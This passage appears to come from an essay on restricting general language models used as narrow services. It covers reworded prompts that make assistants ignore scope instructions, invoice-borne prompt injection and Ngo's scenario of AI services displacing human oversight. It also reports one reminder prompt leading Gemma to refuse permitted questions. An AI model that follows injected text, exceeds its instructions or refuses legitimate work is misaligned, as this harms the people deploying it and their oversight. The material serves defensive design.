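| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a persistent user has a good chance of getting past even a model that rarely fails. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. Lei and colleagues also showed that further rewording could get off-topic answers from ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but they withheld the details.

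Once an assistant has answered one off-topic question, it can be easier to get it to answer another. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 first refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions and 68.9 percent of reworded ones. After it had answered one reworded question, those rates fell to 53.0 and 2.8 percent, probably because the answered question was still in the context window.

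Adding a reminder after each question to follow the original instructions raised Llama-3.3's overall score from 54 to 95. But the same reminder made Google's Gemma-3 (27B) refuse 63 percent of the relevant questions, up from 26 percent.

Lei and colleagues argue that when a model answers a forbidden but harmless question, this is a loss of control and may signal more serious failures. Their main test doesn't establish the link to more serious failures. A bank's assistant might answer a chemistry question and still refuse to reveal a customer's balance, and if it has no access to balances, it can't reveal them. The results show that people can often get a model to use its existing skills despite instructions to the contrary, but not that they can get it to perform every possible computation.

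### Drexler's bounded services

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if restricting a component to one function required removing its other abilities. A company may only need to limit what the whole service does.

Drexler developed this idea in a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which developers build many services that each perform a bounded task with limited resources. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together, the services could then do anything people wanted, although no single service would need to do everything. Many researchers had instead expected advanced AI to be a single agent pursuing open-ended goals.

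In Drexler's account, developers can describe a bounded task by its purpose, its scope of action, its resources and the side effects they allow. One system might run experiments on cancer in particular laboratories, while another writes up the results. Developers can set such limits without understanding a network's internal workings, by controlling what information it receives, what it remembers, how much computing time it gets and which other components it communicates with. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages.

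Drexler's main example is machine translation. A good translation system needs broad knowledge of subjects such as sport, chemistry and history, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. Nobody had to write a formal definition of translation, because the training examples and the measure of success defined the task implicitly.

Drexler also expected training to remove unneeded abilities, because they use up computing resources. A system optimised for one task would have little capacity for others, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Skills far from that task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, would be "reliably absent".

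That prediction failed for services built on general language models. The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2. Training a separate system for each job proved wasteful, and companies now often adapt one large model to many jobs. Pepper, for example, was meant to take burrito orders but could also write Python. Unused skills like this add little to the cost of each job, and removing them takes extra work.

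The translation example has another weakness. Drexler's description of a translation system as a function from text to text also fits a chatbot that writes computer viruses. Requiring the output to be text excludes very little, because text can contain a program, a recipe or a threat. Google's translation system was narrow because of its training. A company that tells a general model to translate needs some other limit, because that model's training was much broader.

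Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler, criticised them in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write the critique, for example, Ngo had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. Ngo also thought that if many services needed similar abilities, combining the services in one system would be more efficient, which is roughly what happened with language models.

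Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The services might then merge into a system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value.

Drexler concedes part of this. He sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, warns that stable components can behave unexpectedly when combined, and doesn't claim that any particular control will be enough. Ngo's objections are strongest for systems that run companies or research programmes, and much weaker for a job such as sorting documents, which is easy to separate from the rest of a business.

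### LangSec for a model's output

In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono apply LangSec to software that receives its input from a language model, focusing on structured outputs and tool calls. A structured output is data in a format that other software can read, such as a form with a name and a whole number for an age. A tool call is a command the model writes to make the surrounding software do something, such as look up the weather or search a database.

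Maitai, a company that hosts language models, analysed its customers' traffic at the researchers' request. About 21.2 percent of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7 percent involved tool calls, with little overlap, so other software had to interpret what the model wrote in roughly half the requests. These figures come from a single company, so they may not be typical. In a survey of five startup founders, four used structured outputs but only one had developed a custom parser to read them.

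The parser that reads a model's output may contain a flaw, as the JBIG2 decoder did. An attacker who can't reach the parser directly could send the model a message that leads it to write text that exploits the flaw. Tool calls carry a similar risk. Some applications run any database query the model writes. They could instead accept only queries in a small, safe language defined beforehand, which could leave out commands that delete data.

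Software can also prevent invalid outputs as the model writes, by tracking the model's place in the grammar and allowing only tokens that could continue a valid answer. If the next character must be a digit, the model can't produce a letter. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest extending this method to more complex rules. They also suggest having AI systems prove that the code they write is correct, and running tools in isolation, for example on a temporary copy of a database.

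A grammar can guarantee that an age in the output is a whole number, but not that it is correct. More complex output formats also need more complex parsers, and von Hippel and Miyazono warn that these parsers could become weird machines themselves.

### A general model that sorts invoices

The precedents support two weaker conclusions. A company should assume that a general model has skills it doesn't need for the job, and the company shouldn't rely on instructions alone to keep outsiders from using those skills. It can still set exact limits on the service.

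Suppose a company uses a general language model only to sort invoices into eight folders, seven for departments and one for invoices a person should check. Suppliers write the invoices, so outsiders control much of the model's input.

In a careless design, the model can read the company's mailbox, answer suppliers and pay bills, but is instructed only to sort the mail. The model might follow those instructions almost all the time, but a single failure could cost the company money.

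In a better design, the model receives the text of one invoice at a time and has no tools and no memory of earlier invoices. The surrounding software lets it return only a number from 1 to 8, and a separate program moves the file.

The model can still do other tasks. A supplier could add a multiple-choice chemistry question to an invoice and ask the model to answer with a folder number. This would be adversarial reprogramming with a sentence instead of a coloured frame. But the answer would contain at most 3 bits of information. Whatever the model computes, the filing program can do only eight things with the invoice, and the company can examine all eight in advance.

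Anyone assessing an AI component has to trace each of its possible outputs to its final effect. Suppose a model sorts bills into folders, and other software automatically pays every bill under $500 in folder 4. Choosing folder 4 for such a bill then amounts to ordering a payment, and a supplier who persuades the model to choose it could get paid for work nobody ordered. To prevent this, the payment software could check each bill against the company's own record of what it bought.

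*MobileGrail* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate phones, offers a useful rule for designs that give a model more authority. Information the agent reads may fill in details of the user's request, but it can't authorise anything further. If a user asks the agent to add a hotel's address to a calendar event, the agent may take the address from the booking. Similarly, an invoice could supply the amount of a payment that an employee had already approved, but no wording in the invoice could approve the payment. On a phone, something still has to judge whether each action falls within the user's request. The sorting model can't make payments, so it doesn't need that judgement for them.

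Handling invoices separately adds a guarantee of the kind Drexler describes. One supplier's invoice can't make the model reveal or misfile another's, because the model never receives them together. If the company later put 50 invoices in each prompt to save money, it would lose that guarantee.

The company has no exact definition of which invoices belong to which department, so it can't guarantee that the model will choose the right folder. It can only estimate the error rate. If it checks 1,000 randomly chosen invoices and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95 percent confident that the model missorts fewer than 0.3 percent of similar invoices. This estimate doesn't cover invoices that someone has written to mislead the model.

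The company may not need a general model for most of this work. If each regular supplier deals with only one department, a table matching supplier numbers to departments can sort their invoices. Such a table can't write Python or answer chemistry questions. With the table in place, the model would handle only invoices from new suppliers.

Someone may eventually ask for the model to explain each choice in a sentence. That would turn a 3-bit answer into free text, which could contain a false statement about an approved payment or a link to a fraudulent website. The clerk who reads the explanation should trust it no more than if the supplier had written it.
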